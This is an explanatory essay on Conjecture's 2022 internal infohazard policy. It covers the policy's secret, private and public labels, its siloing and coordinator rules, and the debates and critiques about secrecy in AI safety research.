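# Conjecture's internal infohazard policy

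## Why did an AI safety company decide to keep some of its research secret?

Conjecture is a London company that researches AI safety. On 29 July 2022 it published its *Internal Infohazard Policy*, the rules its staff follow when they find something that could speed up AI development. Staff label each project secret, private or public, and the label determines whom they may talk to about it.

The rules came from a worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people can do. Conjecture's founders expected AGI soon and thought nobody yet knew how to make it safe. Anything that brought AGI nearer would therefore leave less time for alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue what their makers or users intend. But alignment research can itself bring AGI nearer.

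### The company and the group it came from

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture, which announced its launch in a post on 8 April 2022. Its investors were venture capitalists and technology figures, including Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe. Leahy, then chief executive, explained the choice of investors in *AMA Conjecture, A New Alignment Startup*, a question session started by his colleague adamShimi (2022). The founders wanted around eight digits of funding quickly, and charitable funders did not usually give that much to an unproven team. In return, the company would build software products using its own language models. It planned to train models for both research and products, keeping them close to the best then available but behind the frontier. Its staff would therefore be working closely with the kind of knowledge they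 wanted to keep from spreading.

Most of the early staff came from EleutherAI, which Leahy and Black had both helped run. Pablo, in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on Conjecture, describes EleutherAI as a decentralised collective of volunteers who build large language models and release them openly. The founders started Conjecture, rather than stay and find EleutherAI more computing power, because they wanted an organisation that could direct its resources and its information. Conjecture gives this in its policy as a major reason the company exists.

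### Two meanings of one word

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined "information hazard" in 2011. According to the *Information Hazards* page on the forum LessWrong, he meant a risk from spreading true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". The definition is broad, and people came to use the short form, infohazard, for two different things, which Conjecture separates at the start of its policy. Some information harms the person who hears it, who would rather not have heard it. Other information may do the hearer no harm but makes collective destruction more likely as it spreads. Conjecture's rules cover only the second kind, and within it only information that speeds up progress towards AGI. The clearest example is code that trains neural networks faster. The rules don't cover news that would merely embarrass the company.

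Two weeks before the policy appeared, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on AI risk, had objected to this double use in *Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info*. Yudkowsky wanted to keep the word for information such as spoilers, which people ask not to be told. By contrast, reading the DNA sequence of smallpox harms nobody's mind, but the world is safer if nobody has it. Yudkowsky also did not want the mystical overtones "infohazard" had picked up to attach to ordinary dangerous knowledge. After trying "sociohazard", Yudkowsky settled on "exfohazard" for information that harms people other than the one who learns it. One commenter preferred to leave Bostrom's broad term to those already using it in fields such as biodefence. Yudkowsky and others commented on Conjecture's draft, but the company kept "infohazard".

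The distinction matters because people who hold a secret cannot always count on the listener to help keep it. A reader avoiding spoilers will help, but an engineer benefits from hearing about a faster way to train a network and may benefit more from using it.

### Leahy's case for silence by default

Leahy explained the reasoning in April 2022, before Conjecture had a written policy. A reader of the company's launch post noticed that it would disclose nothing by default and asked whether the EleutherAI people had changed their minds. Leahy replied in a comment that infohazards had been difficult to handle at EleutherAI because a public, open-source community has limited ability to contain what its members discover.

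Leahy thought it "almost guaranteed" that serious work on aligning systems built with current methods would turn up ideas that raise capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do and the techniques that let them do more. Language models are less useful when they don't reliably do what their users want, so safety work that partly fixes this also makes a better product. The example people in the field argue about most is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and the model is trained to give answers more like the ones they preferred. When safety work speeds up capabilities as a side effect, the speed-up is called a capabilities externality, because the risk falls on everyone.

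Another reason for secrecy was that a company can publish withheld research later but cannot take back what it has published. Leahy called the spread of information a one-way street and concluded that sharing should be deliberate. He wanted to give people time to decide before the information got out, not to make publication as hard as possible. Likewise, Conjecture would not release models by default but might release them case by case, after asking alignment researchers outside the company. In the question session that adamShimi opened, Leahy contrasted this with having to do "retroactive damage control".

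A withheld finding can still be published later, whereas publication can't be undone. But withholding also does harm that can't be undone. If a finding is kept secret for two years, other safety researchers lose two years in which they could have built on it. Leahy's argument therefore supports a short delay before publication better than a long one.

None of this yet explains why a company should keep secrets from its own employees. For that Conjecture offers some arithmetic in the policy, under the slogan "trust does not scale". Suppose that each of 30 people keeps every secret with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that all 30 do so is *p* to the power of 30:

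| Chance that one person keeps every secret | Chance that all 30 do |
|---|---|
| 99% | 74% |
| 95% | 21% |
| 90% | 4% |

The company did not base the percentages in the left-hand column on measurements, and real leaks are not independent, since one careless conversation makes the next easier. Still, it is hard to dispute that a large enough group will probably leak, even if each member is very reliable.

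### How much evidence should it take to speed up AGI?

Conjecture's staff returned to the subject in two essays in February 2023. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* argues that anyone who puts the chance of catastrophe from unaligned AGI above 10% should regard speeding up public progress towards AGI as obviously bad, and should treat arguments for doing it the way most people treat arguments for theft. In its view, circumstances may require it, but the case must be overwhelming, not just plausible or even convincing. The essay gives two reasons for setting the bar so high. Capabilities work brings money and prestige, so people will find arguments for it, good or bad. Any one group can also push capabilities forward without asking the rest.

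They then dispute two common defences, using the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's writing on RLHF as the example for both. The first is that others would soon have made the same advance anyway. Conjecture's staff answer that the field is less efficient than this implies, and that what looks obvious to one researcher may not occur to another for years. The second is that it is better to draw out "overhangs", abilities that lie unused in existing models, now than to have them all arrive at once and surprise the world. The staff answer that drawing out an unused ability is simply discovering a capability sooner. They cite chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model is made to write out its reasoning step by step. By their account, a small circle around the game AI Dungeon knew of it for a few years before it became common knowledge, and laboratories started training models to do it only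 after that.

The essay also included a graph of exponential progress, meant to show that a small push today brings disaster much closer. A commenter who had worked on alignment at DeepMind disputed this. If capabilities *C* grow exponentially, so that d*C*/d*t* = *kC*, then a discovery that multiplies *C* by a factor *f* brings every later threshold forward by (ln *f*)/*k*, whether it comes early or late. A doubling, for example, saves one doubling time. The commenter added that the "small" push in the graph amounted to a third to a half of all the time left. Conjecture's side replied that the graph only illustrated compounding, as when a discovery attracts two billion dollars of investment that then grows by 20% a year.

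The commenter has the stronger argument. On an exponential path, a discovery shortens the timeline by the time the rest of the field would have needed to make the same progress, and compounding adds nothing to that. Another commenter suggested that growth might be faster than exponential. If it were hyperbolic, with d*C*/d*t* proportional to *C*², the same proportional gain would save more time the earlier it came, but nobody in the thread showed that AI progress follows that pattern. There is still a simpler case for secrecy. Withholding a trick may delay the field by perhaps a few weeks if the trick is obvious, but by years if it is not, which is why the chain-of-thought story matters more to Conjecture's argument than the graph does. It is only one example, however, and the same commenter doubted that the delay had slowed progress "drastically".

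In *AGI in sight*, published three days later, staff gave a significant probability to AGI within five years and said they knew of no obstacle likely to withstand a determined effort for more than six months. They listed eight arguments they kept hearing against slowing down. Some held that it would be better for us to get there first than an authoritarian country or a less careful company. Others held that speed would improve safety, because stronger AI could help with safety research, because building AGI early would leave more time to study it, or because an early AGI would have less computing power to use in a takeover. The rest held that safety was a minor problem, that policymakers would bungle a slowdown, or that a large accident before then might alert the public to the danger. Conjecture's staff hardly answered these arguments individually. Their main response was that far more people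 have an interest in racing than in slowing down. That may explain why there are so many arguments for racing, but it does not show that any of them is wrong.

They also invited readers who still saw major obstacles to AGI to say so, but asked them not to name the obstacles. One commenter, who had worked in AI on and off since 1979, complied with mixed feelings, but later named the obstacle because someone else had published a long post about it.

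### The EleutherAI record

Critics of the company pointed out in June 2023 that Leahy had not always been so careful. In 2019, as a student, he made a partial copy of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI was then releasing in stages. He published the training code and some smaller models in July, but others talked him out of publishing the full version until November, a week after OpenAI had released its own. In 2021, he and EleutherAI argued that releasing large language models would help alignment. In February 2022, the group released GPT-NeoX-20B, which it believed was the largest model of its kind then open to the public. Five months later, Conjecture introduced one of the most restrictive policies at any AI company. The critics doubted that Leahy would keep to this position because he had changed his views so often.

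They also argued that EleutherAI had contributed to the race it worried about. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, had recruited much of its first team from EleutherAI's chat server, and most of the research EleutherAI published while Leahy was there was on capabilities. They granted that safety researchers had made good use of the open models and that Leahy's reasons for releasing them were plausible.

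Conjecture's leadership used that concession in their reply. They said that whether to release small open models had been a question of costs and benefits, which the critics were treating as rashness. They blamed the race on OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, which they believed were building superintelligence by choice rather than under market pressure.

Leahy had defended the releases earlier, in the session that adamShimi opened. He thought the danger of large language models came from people knowing that they were possible and that they improved predictably with size. Once that was public, giving researchers the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would help alignment more than it hurt. He added that EleutherAI had never released everything it had. The two positions are therefore less contradictory than the dates suggest, because if the danger lies in ideas, releasing a known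 kind of model reveals little compared with publishing a new training method. But Leahy was arguing that the benefits outweighed the harm. By February 2023 Conjecture's staff were asking for much more than that from anyone whose work might speed up AGI, and I doubt the GPT-NeoX release would have passed their test.

### Earlier attempts, and why Conjecture published its own

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, had closed off most of its research in 2018. In its *2018 Update* (2018), MIRI announced that results would stay internal unless someone decided to release them, usually for a specific safety benefit. It did this partly because nobody could tell where a basic insight would lead. An insight might be like interval arithmetic, a way of tracking rounding errors that doesn't make computers faster, or like probability theory, which can't sort pictures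 of cats by itself but was central to discovering the methods that can.

MIRI's other main reason was that its researchers believed secrecy helped them think. They had noticed themselves flinching from ideas that might turn out to be dangerous, and they reported thinking more freely in closed retreats, where everyone knew nothing would be shared outside. This evidence is self-reported, by people who liked the arrangement. MIRI also expected secrecy to make recruitment and fundraising harder and to reduce outside feedback, and it called these drawbacks substantial. Conjecture's position was nearly the opposite. Its policy describes 99% of ideas as "brain food" whose whole value lies in being shared, so each secret is a loss the company accepts for the sake of safety.

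In September 2020 the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy asked for common rules in a post titled *Needed: AI infohazard policy*. Kosoy wrote that organisations might well have their own rules but did not share or coordinate them, and that individual researchers could not be expected to work out alone which results to publish and what to do with the rest. Kosoy offered questions for such a policy to answer and acknowledged not having the answers.

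Conjecture's document was an attempt to set rules for sharing research, and Kosoy was among those who commented on the draft. Conjecture gave three reasons for making it public. The first was accountability, since a company that has announced its rules can be shamed for breaking them. The second was collaboration, because two organisations with similar rules can talk more freely when both know what may be passed on and to whom. Conjecture admitted that this trust rested mostly on the threat of a ruined reputation, but thought that was enough in such a small field. Third, it hoped others would improve on the text, which its own reviewers had disagreed about. Conjecture later said that other organisations had voiced support but had not publicly committed to anything similar.

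## How does the policy label information and limit who hears it?

Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* applies to employees, interns and outside collaborators. It covers only direct infohazards about AGI capabilities, and the company must explicitly extend the scope to conceal anything else. Conjecture designed the rules to prevent leaks, mostly accidental ones, and left spies to later security policies.

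### What counts as an infohazard

Conjecture lists five things that staff should presume to be hazardous if they get out:

1. code that trains neural networks faster
2. a new technique for training them faster
3. a new theory that leads to such techniques
4. the fact that Conjecture has used, built or deployed an already published technique for faster training
5. the fact that Conjecture is interested in doing so

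Conjecture includes the last two because they draw attention to the technique, even though anyone can already read about it. Bostrom calls this an attention hazard. Someone looking for a way to do harm has a huge number of options, and learns a lot from seeing which ones a knowledgeable person takes seriously. Similarly, researchers have published far more tricks for speeding up training than any one laboratory can try. If a competent team with its own large models picks one of them, other laboratories know where to look first.

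All five examples concern training speed. Chain-of-thought prompting, which Conjecture's staff later used to show how long a discovery can stay among a few people, does not make training faster, so the list would not have covered it. One reader of the LessWrong post wrote that, apart from the five examples, the document described a process and did not help anyone decide whether a particular idea was hazardous, or why. The reader supposed that project leads and the coordinator used their own judgement, or that Conjecture had written criteria and was keeping them private. Another reader asked what to do when discussing capabilities with a friend to convince them that AGI is near, and the rules don't settle that either.

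The complaint is fair, and Conjecture partly conceded it in the post, promising to revisit the question after some months and write better guidelines for choosing labels. Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), the shorter version on the company's website, contains neither the promise nor the guidelines.

By default, any new technical or conceptual project that "could conceivably lead to capabilities progress" should start as a secret. Read literally, this covers nearly all of Conjecture's research, since Leahy thought serious alignment work was almost certain to produce such ideas. But in one of the example scenarios that Conjecture keeps with the policy, an employee thinks an experiment has a very small chance of improving capabilities, and Conjecture says the employee can discuss it openly if it would also help alignment. Staff therefore have to weigh an idea's risk against its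 usefulness, with no figure for either. A precise test may be impossible, because people usually can't tell beforehand which leaks will do serious damage, but a few more worked examples, with reasons, would have helped.

### Three labels

| Label | Who may know | How staff may share it |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | People listed by name, always including the infohazard coordinator | Only with people on the list, apart from facts the group has agreed to share more widely |
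| Private | Listed groups, such as Conjecture and another safety organisation | With members of those groups, but not in papers, on forums or in large chat channels |
| Public | Anyone | Freely, but with some discretion |

The coordinator, initially Leahy, has access to every secret and private project and helps staff with doubtful cases. Conjecture told staff to use the private label sparingly, because it isn't always clear who belongs to a group and nobody can keep track of every conversation within it. The public label covers anything that has ever appeared on a forum. Staff can relabel such material later, but they should assume it will stay public.

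Where possible, the policy labels whole projects and code repositories rather than single ideas, which are harder to keep track of. This means harmless results are restricted along with dangerous ones from the same project. Conjecture accepted this to keep the number of secrets small, though it allowed exceptions for ideas that don't fit into any project.

Every secret or private project has an access document, which lists who knows about the project and what they may tell others. Only people on the project can open it. Conjecture acknowledged that the list is a minor security risk, but without it members could not be sure whom they could talk to.

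Whitelisted information is the facts about a secret project that its members may share more widely. Suppose a project needs half of the company's computers for a week, and its members want to tell their colleagues this. They must first write the fact into the access document, and everyone who knows the secret must agree. Sharing it without that agreement is a breach, even for the coordinator. Whitelisted facts become private rather than public, so nobody may post them online.

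Siloing, or keeping a project's details from colleagues who don't work on it, follows a "need to know" rule. An employee may tell a colleague that she works on a secret project, but nothing more about it. Ideally, people outside these projects would not know how many there are or who works on which.

Conjecture also asks staff to discuss secret and private projects aloud rather than in writing where they can. Writing is riskier because it spreads ideas better than speech, and because software often records messages and documents without their authors noticing. The company warns in particular about Google Docs, where deleted text survives in the version history. This rule must be a burden on a research team, since a newcomer has less to read and depends more on what colleagues remember to mention.

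### How much does siloing help?

By Conjecture's arithmetic, if each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping every secret, there is only a 21% chance that all of them do. The company did not publish a matching calculation for silos, but it is easy to make one. Suppose there are six secrets and 30 people, each with a 5% chance of lapsing. Assume also that lapses are independent and that a person who lapses leaks everything they know. If all 30 people know all six secrets, a single lapse releases everything, and the expected number of leaked secrets is

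6 × (1 − 0.95³⁰) ≈ 4.7.

If six groups of five people hold one secret each, the expected number is

6 × (1 − 0.95⁵) ≈ 1.4.

The chance that at least one secret gets out is 79% with or without silos, because the same 30 people can lapse, but silos reduce how much each lapse gives away. They help less once the coordinator is counted, because he is in every group. Adding him as a sixth member of each group raises the expected number of leaked secrets to about 1.6, and there is a 5% chance that he leaks all six at once.

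These assumptions are crude. Someone with one secret will probably lapse less often than someone with six, so silos may do better than this, but they may also do worse because friends in different groups talk to each other. Conjecture also gives no time period for its percentages. If 99% were a person's chance of keeping quiet for one year, the chance that all 30 did so would fall from 74% after one year to 40% after three.

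Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, included time in a similar model and estimated the leak rate from real cases. If *N* people each have a yearly chance *p* of exposing a secret, the chance of exposure within *t* years is

1 − e^(−*t*[1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*]).

Grimes used three scandals that insiders had exposed: the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee syphilis experiment and the FBI's faulty forensic science. These gave yearly exposure rates of between about 4 and 250 in a million per person. Even at the higher rate, a secret shared by 30 people would have less than a 4% chance of exposure in five years, which makes Conjecture's figures look very pessimistic.

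But Grimes intended these rates as lower bounds and deliberately overcounted the people involved, for example by assuming that all 30,000 of the agency's staff knew about PRISM. The scandals also became public, whereas a training trick could leak in a remark to a friend at another laboratory without anyone at Conjecture finding out. The rates are therefore a poor check on Conjecture's percentages. Grimes's more useful conclusion is that secrets of this kind probably last because few people know them, not because those people are unusually discreet.

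Conjecture warns employees about confiding in romantic partners for the same reason. If one employee may confide in a partner, so may the others, and everyone then depends on the discretion of people they did not choose. An employee who thinks telling a partner is worth the risk has to ask the team to add the partner to the list.

### From first suspicion to a slip at a conference

In an invented example, a researcher works on a public interpretability project, which studies what happens inside neural networks. She notices that one part of a network stops changing early in training. If this is generally true, engineers could save computing time by no longer updating that part.

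She should treat the finding as hazardous until she has checked. She talks privately to the project lead or the coordinator instead of mentioning it in the team's chat channel. They can start a separate secret project to find out whether the trick works. If it doesn't, they can make the result public. If it does, the new project stays secret, and if the trick looks dangerous enough, the original project may have to become secret too.

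The coordinator and the project lead go through four questions before they label a new project:

- *What information does it cover?* The early-settling effect and any code that exploits it.
- *In what form does the information already exist?* A notebook and two graphs.
- *Who knows, and who should?* The researcher, the lead and the coordinator know, and an engineer needs to know in order to run the test.
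- *What label do they propose?* Secret.

They write the four names in the access document and move the notebook and graphs to a folder that only those four can open. The coordinator should normally agree to the label, since anyone may ask to start a project as a secret and he has to justify a refusal. The researcher can no longer ask the rest of the company about the effect, though Conjecture says that asking many people questions "helps a lot".

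If someone from another safety organisation asks a Conjecture employee at an effective altruism conference what she and her colleagues are working on, she can describe the public projects and say that Conjecture also has private and secret ones it does not discuss. She may also mention a private project if the other person belongs to a group with access to it. If someone describes an idea close to her own, she can listen but can't share what she knows, even if they may never meet again. If that person is explaining the idea to a crowd and she wants to warn them, Conjecture advises her to do so only if she is confident that she won't give anything away.

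Then, while describing her public work, she accidentally tells two people that part of the network settles early, and realises her mistake just after the conversation. Conjecture advises her to tell the project lead and the coordinator first and decide with them what to do, even if she wants to go straight back and ask the listeners to keep it to themselves. This seems right, because the listeners may have thought nothing of the remark, and a request for silence would show them that it was valuable. As Bostrom wrote, "Secrets have a special allure", and people may put more effort into an idea once they notice someone trying to conceal it.

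### Can staff be honest about having secrets?

Conjecture asks its staff to aim for meta-honesty. They should not volunteer that they are keeping a secret, but if asked directly, they should say that they follow a policy of withholding some information and explain why. The term comes from Yudkowsky's essay *Meta-Honesty*, which sets the more demanding standard of being at least as honest as an unusually honest person and telling people who ask when one would lie. Conjecture applied the idea to staying silent, and its rules do not permit staff to lie.

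The company's list of best practices, by contrast, says that refusing to talk is sometimes best, but that it is usually easier and safer to avoid implying that infohazards exist and to talk about other work. A researcher who talks freely about three topics but refuses to discuss a fourth reveals that the fourth is sensitive. Yudkowsky similarly argues that answering "I can't confirm or deny" protects a secret only if the speaker also gives that answer when there is nothing to hide, which nobody can do consistently in ordinary conversation. Conjecture partly addresses this by letting all staff say that secret projects exist, so that saying so doesn't reveal whether the speaker works on one.

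Changing the subject can still be misleading. In *The Onion Test for Personal and Institutional Honesty*, Messinger and Critch propose that each layer of a person or institution may hide the layers inside it but should not mislead people about them. Someone who gets further in may learn new things, but shouldn't be shocked by the kind of thing they learn. Conjecture largely passes this test as a company, because it has told the public that it withholds findings about capabilities. An individual employee can still fail it. Suppose the researcher now works only on the secret project and someone asks what she does all day. She can list the company's public projects, but she shouldn't let the listener think she works on them. If the listener presses her, she has to say that she can't discuss her work, which reveals that it is secret.

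In such a case meta-honesty should take precedence, because it is part of the policy itself. Conjecture offers the best practices only for employees to consider, and the version on its website leaves them out. One reader of the post suggested making these moments easier with approved statements that staff could rehearse and colleagues could check beforehand for accidental hints. The reader admitted that this would create a collection of highly sensitive text. Approved statements still seem better than asking people to improvise an answer that is both honest and uninformative.

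### The strain on staff

Conjecture admitted that secrecy can take an emotional toll. Its staff were generally young and mostly immigrants, and most of them socialised mainly with colleagues, largely by talking about projects and ideas. The company's first response was that the difficulty of keeping secrets should be "embraced" and that by default it should not employ people who struggle with it. But it also recognised that it could not select people perfectly, partly because applicants cannot predict how they will cope. Staff well-being matters for secrecy as well as for its own sake, because a stressed or isolated person is more likely to leak.

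The company expected the risk to be greatest when someone's main project is secret, when that project is long or frightening, and when their trusted friends are outside the silo. It considered two measures but guaranteed neither. People could have some open work alongside their secret projects, and each silo could include a trusted person for emotional support, who would know the outline of the project but not the technical details.

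A support person would be one more person who could leak. If each person is 95% reliable, adding a sixth member to a group of five raises the chance of a leak from 23% to 26%. But if the support made each of the other five just under 96% reliable, the chance of a leak would be no higher than before. That is a small improvement, so the remedy seems easy to justify even on Conjecture's own terms. Two colleagues volunteered as confidants for staff who preferred not to go to the founders, but the rules barred employees from telling a confidant what a secret project was about unless the confidant was on its list.

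Later research supports the concern about isolation. Slepian, Anicich and Halevy (2024), in *Secrets at work*, ran a series of studies with 12,211 participants. In the first, 592 British and American employees described 3,046 workplace secrets. Secrets they still had to keep made them feel slightly more isolated than secrets they no longer had to keep. The two kinds did not reliably differ in how stressful they were, though more isolating secrets were also more stressful. In a survey of US federal employees, people whose jobs required secrecy reported more stress but also found their work more meaningful. Secrecy may not be the cause, because such jobs differ from others in many ways.

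Slepian and colleagues also found that keeping an employer's secrets made people feel higher in status. Conjecture wanted to avoid this, so it told staff that access to a secret was no sign of rank and that a junior engineer might know things a senior one did not. It also didn't want anyone to lose social standing for keeping a secret. A written policy can help with the second aim, because employees can point to a rule instead of making excuses to their colleagues. It is much less likely to stop people from feeling important when someone tells them a secret.

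Getting people to admit that they are struggling may be the hardest problem. Conjecture invited staff to raise concerns with senior management, but told them in the same document that it would rather not employ people who find secrets difficult. In a discussion of secrecy at MIRI, an engineer who had done classified work at an American company described a similar conflict. The company's employees were supposed to report mental health problems to the security office, but expected that they could lose their clearance for doing so.

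## Who decides what is released, and who checks the decision-maker?

Employees who struggled with a secret could go to senior management, and the most senior manager, Leahy, also had the most power over secrets. As infohazard coordinator, he could see every secret and private project, partly because Conjecture thought that whoever ran the company needed to know what it was working on and what it was deliberately leaving alone. On a joint project with another organisation, each side's coordinator had access.

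### What the coordinator can do

A member of a secret project who wants to bring in a colleague talks to the project lead, then tells all the current members and gives them a chance to object. Leahy can admit the colleague over a member's objection, or refuse even if nobody objects. Conjecture expected him to veto a unanimous team only when he had private information that made the addition a bad idea. He might know, for example, that the colleague had been careless with another secret. But the team can't check a reason he isn't free to tell them, so this limit on the veto depends on his honesty.

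He can stop a secret from spreading on his own authority, but to turn down a request for a new secret project, he must show that the matter is too complicated to accept straight away. This fits the company's view that it can always publish later. His mistakes will therefore probably leave too few people informed, and the people left out can't complain about something they have never heard of.

If Leahy could no longer do the job, it would pass to Alfour, then Black, then "Adam", presumably the adamShimi who opened the question session. The website version lists this order by job title in one passage, from the chief executive down to the research leads, and by name in another. The two lists match only while these people keep their current jobs.

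A successor might also have trouble finding the secrets, because outsiders can't read the access documents. If Leahy left suddenly, Alfour might have to wait for each team to disclose its secrets. Conjecture may have dealt with this in its unpublished rules on storing information.

### Changing a label

Anyone can propose a new label for an existing project. Whose agreement they need depends on the change:

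| Change | What Conjecture requires |
|---|---|
| Secret to private | Agreement from every project member and the coordinator |
| Private to public | Agreement from every project member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Public to private | Staff should avoid this, and make the information secret if it is dangerous enough to withdraw |
| Private or public to secret | Agreement from the coordinator and, in most cases, the project lead |

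Conjecture reserves the change from private to secret for particularly sensitive information, and whoever proposes it has to make the case. One reason for caution is the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to suppress something draws attention to it. When a project becomes secret, the team should if possible contact everyone who already knows about it, ask them to read the policy and add their names to the list. People who have left the project go on a separate list, since they still know the secret.

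A project can start as a secret almost on request, but making it secret later is harder, and making a secret project public is harder still. A cautious project lead therefore has good reason to ask for secrecy at the start, and the project is then likely to stay secret.

Leahy must agree before a secret project becomes private. The rule for making a private project public doesn't mention him, though he may count as a member of the project. It instead requires approval from people outside both the project and the company, which no other step in the procedure does.

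### The outside reviewers

In the LessWrong post, Conjecture wrote that it was still contacting possible reviewers and would name them once they had confirmed. Its examples were Yudkowsky, Christiano and the alignment researchers Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth, all four of whom had commented on the draft. They would have brought their own views, since Conjecture's staff later used Christiano's writing to illustrate arguments they thought people should reject.

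The website version keeps the rule but drops the names and the note about contacting people. Further down, Conjecture still refers readers to the list of "Trusted Sources" above, which has been removed. The company's site also has a full copy of the original post, in which Conjecture says it is "in the process of reaching out". No public evidence shows that anyone agreed to serve or that a panel ever reviewed a finding. Conjecture could have set up a panel privately, but it had published its rules so that others could hold it to them, which would have been a good reason to announce the reviewers too.

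Conjecture also did not specify how many reviewers there would be, what counted as a strong majority, how long reviewers could take or how they would see the work. A team would presumably have to add them to the project's list before consulting them.

Without a panel, no private project could become public under the rules as written. Conjecture kept publishing research after July 2022, but it may have labelled that work public from the start, so its publications don't show whether it followed this procedure.

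### Consensus and delay

A commenter from Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong, called the policy fairly thoughtful but was worried by its rules for changing labels. The commenter opposed consensus decisions in any organisation that has to move fast, and would have preferred one person to own each decision. Failing that, the commenter suggested that blocking a change should require objections from several people.

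Another reader pointed out that the more people know a secret, the harder it becomes to share it with the rest of the company. This reader wanted the number of votes needed to grow more slowly than the group. A simple calculation shows how much difference these proposals could make. Suppose each member independently favours a change with a probability of 90%. The chance that the change goes through is then:

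| Members | One objection blocks it | Two objections block it | Three objections block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 92% | 99% |
| 10 | 35% | 74% | 93% |
| 20 | 12% | 39% | 68% |

Under Conjecture's rule, shown in the first column of percentages, a group of twenty would rarely agree to a change. If it took one objection to block a change in a group of five and three in a group of twenty, the chances of approval would be 59% and 68%, so group size would matter little.

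In practice, colleagues talk to each other and often end up agreeing, so twenty people would probably be unanimous more than 12% of the time. Requiring unanimity also has an advantage in a small team of five, because one person may notice a danger that the other four have missed. It makes less sense in a large team, because the most widely known secrets are also the most likely to have leaked already.

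The Lightcone commenter also expected outside reviewers to take months over something that should take days. Lightcone staff assumed any outside party would be too slow and tried not to depend on one. The commenter suggested getting reviewers to agree in advance to vote within a set time, a month for example. Delay seems a bigger problem than disagreement. If four reviewers each had a 90% chance of approving a release, at least three would approve it 95% of the time.

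Leahy himself could become a bottleneck in the same way. Someone with great power over a project but little contact with it tends to slow it down, the commenter argued, and proposed deadlines for the coordinator:

- answer questions about sharing a private project the same day, ideally within three hours
- decide within two days whether a secret project can add a collaborator
- give a view on a change of label within five working days, and either refuse it or have a plan for it under way within two weeks of the request

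Otherwise, the commenter predicted, a project would one day finish two months late because the coordinator was always busy and the team had therefore put off sharing it with three useful colleagues.

Conjecture set no deadlines for decisions, and some of the delay was deliberate. It calls the time the process takes "a feature and not a bug", even for an employee who may not get another chance to talk to someone. That is sensible when the alternative is an impulsive conversation, but it doesn't justify keeping a team waiting because Leahy is busy. With a deadline, he would have to answer in time but could still refuse.

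### Should a second person know everything?

The same commenter thought that secrecy would make Leahy's own job harder, because strategic decisions are very difficult to make without anyone to discuss them with, and Leahy would know many secrets that no one else in the company knew in full. The commenter recommended that two people know everything, as far as possible, but admitted being unsure how to handle secrecy in general and finding it a heavy personal burden.

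A second person would add some risk. In the earlier example of six silos, adding one more person to every group raises the expected number of leaked secrets from about 1.6 to 1.8. The chance that someone leaks all six at once rises from 5% to just under 10%.

That is a noticeable cost, but the benefits seem larger. Leahy would have someone to tell him when his overall plan was wrong. If he left, his successor would already know what the company was hiding. A second person could also judge whether Leahy had a good reason for a veto, which nobody else can do under the current rules. Alfour was the obvious choice, since he was a founder and next in line.

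### Who rules on a leak?

Conjecture asks employees and interns to sign nondisclosure agreements that repeat the policy. Anyone who intentionally breaks the rules, including senior leaders, loses their job immediately. Leahy decides whether a leak was intentional and may do so alone, but the process must be transparent to everyone who knows the secret. Conjecture relies on his concern for his reputation to keep him fair.

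This is a weak check when silos work as intended. In a group of five, only a few people can see how he reached the verdict, and he could later judge any of them. The rest of the staff would see a colleague leave but couldn't find out whether the decision was fair.

If someone accuses Leahy, Alfour rules on the case, and Conjecture "may opt" to bring in the outside reviewers but does not have to. Outside review would be most valuable here, because Alfour would be judging his chief executive and fellow founder. Alfour also might not know the secret, and Leahy would normally have the final word on letting him into the project. An accusation would presumably override that, but Conjecture did not write this down.

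Conjecture promised to be lenient about mistakes, particularly in the first few months, and asked staff to report them quickly so that it could improve the rules. It also promised not to fire anyone for raising a concern in good faith, unless they had shared something in a particularly egregious way. The leniency makes sense, because a company often learns of an accidental leak only when the person responsible reports it. But an employee who admits a leak still has to trust Leahy to believe that it was an accident.

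Every quarter, the whole company is supposed to discuss what has gone well and badly with the policy, and employees can suggest changes to it at any time. But they can't use the meeting to review Leahy's decisions about particular secrets, since most employees aren't allowed to know those secrets.

### Does the policy give the chief executive too much power?

Anonymous critics writing as Omega examined Leahy's record in June 2023. They regarded siloing as fairly standard, comparing it with practice at hedge funds and in classified research, but worried that it gave Leahy even more power than the head of a typical technology company. Staff might not know the details of much of Conjecture's work, or even that it existed. That would make it hard for them to judge the company's strategy, and they might not know whether they were adding to the risks from AI. The critics were unsure how serious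 this was because they didn't know how much Conjecture was keeping from its own staff.

The policy supports their argument. Conjecture lists several reasons for sharing information within a company, such as knowing where to aim research, checking that people are doing useful work and avoiding duplicate projects. With silos, only Leahy can do these things for the company as a whole. An employee who suspects that two secret projects would be dangerous in combination can discuss this only with him.

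A commenter defended the arrangement, arguing that centralised control would be bad if the person in charge stood to gain by betraying the world, but that Leahy does not want to destroy himself and everyone he loves. The commenter trusted the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic for much the same reason and worried more about careless employees and outsiders. This is an awkward defence for Conjecture, since its leaders believed that those three companies were endangering everyone by choice. It also addresses only the risk that Leahy might act in bad faith. He could misjudge a finding in good faith, and secrecy leaves fewer people able to tell him so.

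Conjecture's leaders called the critique a hit piece and declined to answer it point by point, so they did not address the argument about Leahy's power. They said that in August 2022 they had discussed their strategy with about 15 grantmakers and with the team at the FTX Future Fund, a charitable funder. They described this as a deeper audit than almost any other technical safety organisation had undergone. The discussions may have been a useful test of the strategy, but Conjecture's leaders did not claim to have shown the funders any secret projects, and one round can't replace continuing oversight.

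The critics also doubted that the policy would last. As they understood it, Leahy or a majority of the owners could overturn it, and commercial pressure might tempt them to. One commenter rejected most of the critique and thought merely having such a document put Conjecture far ahead of OpenAI and Anthropic, but wanted to hear more about whether the policy would last. Omega replied that the policy "has no legal force" and was therefore weaker than the corporate governance of either company.

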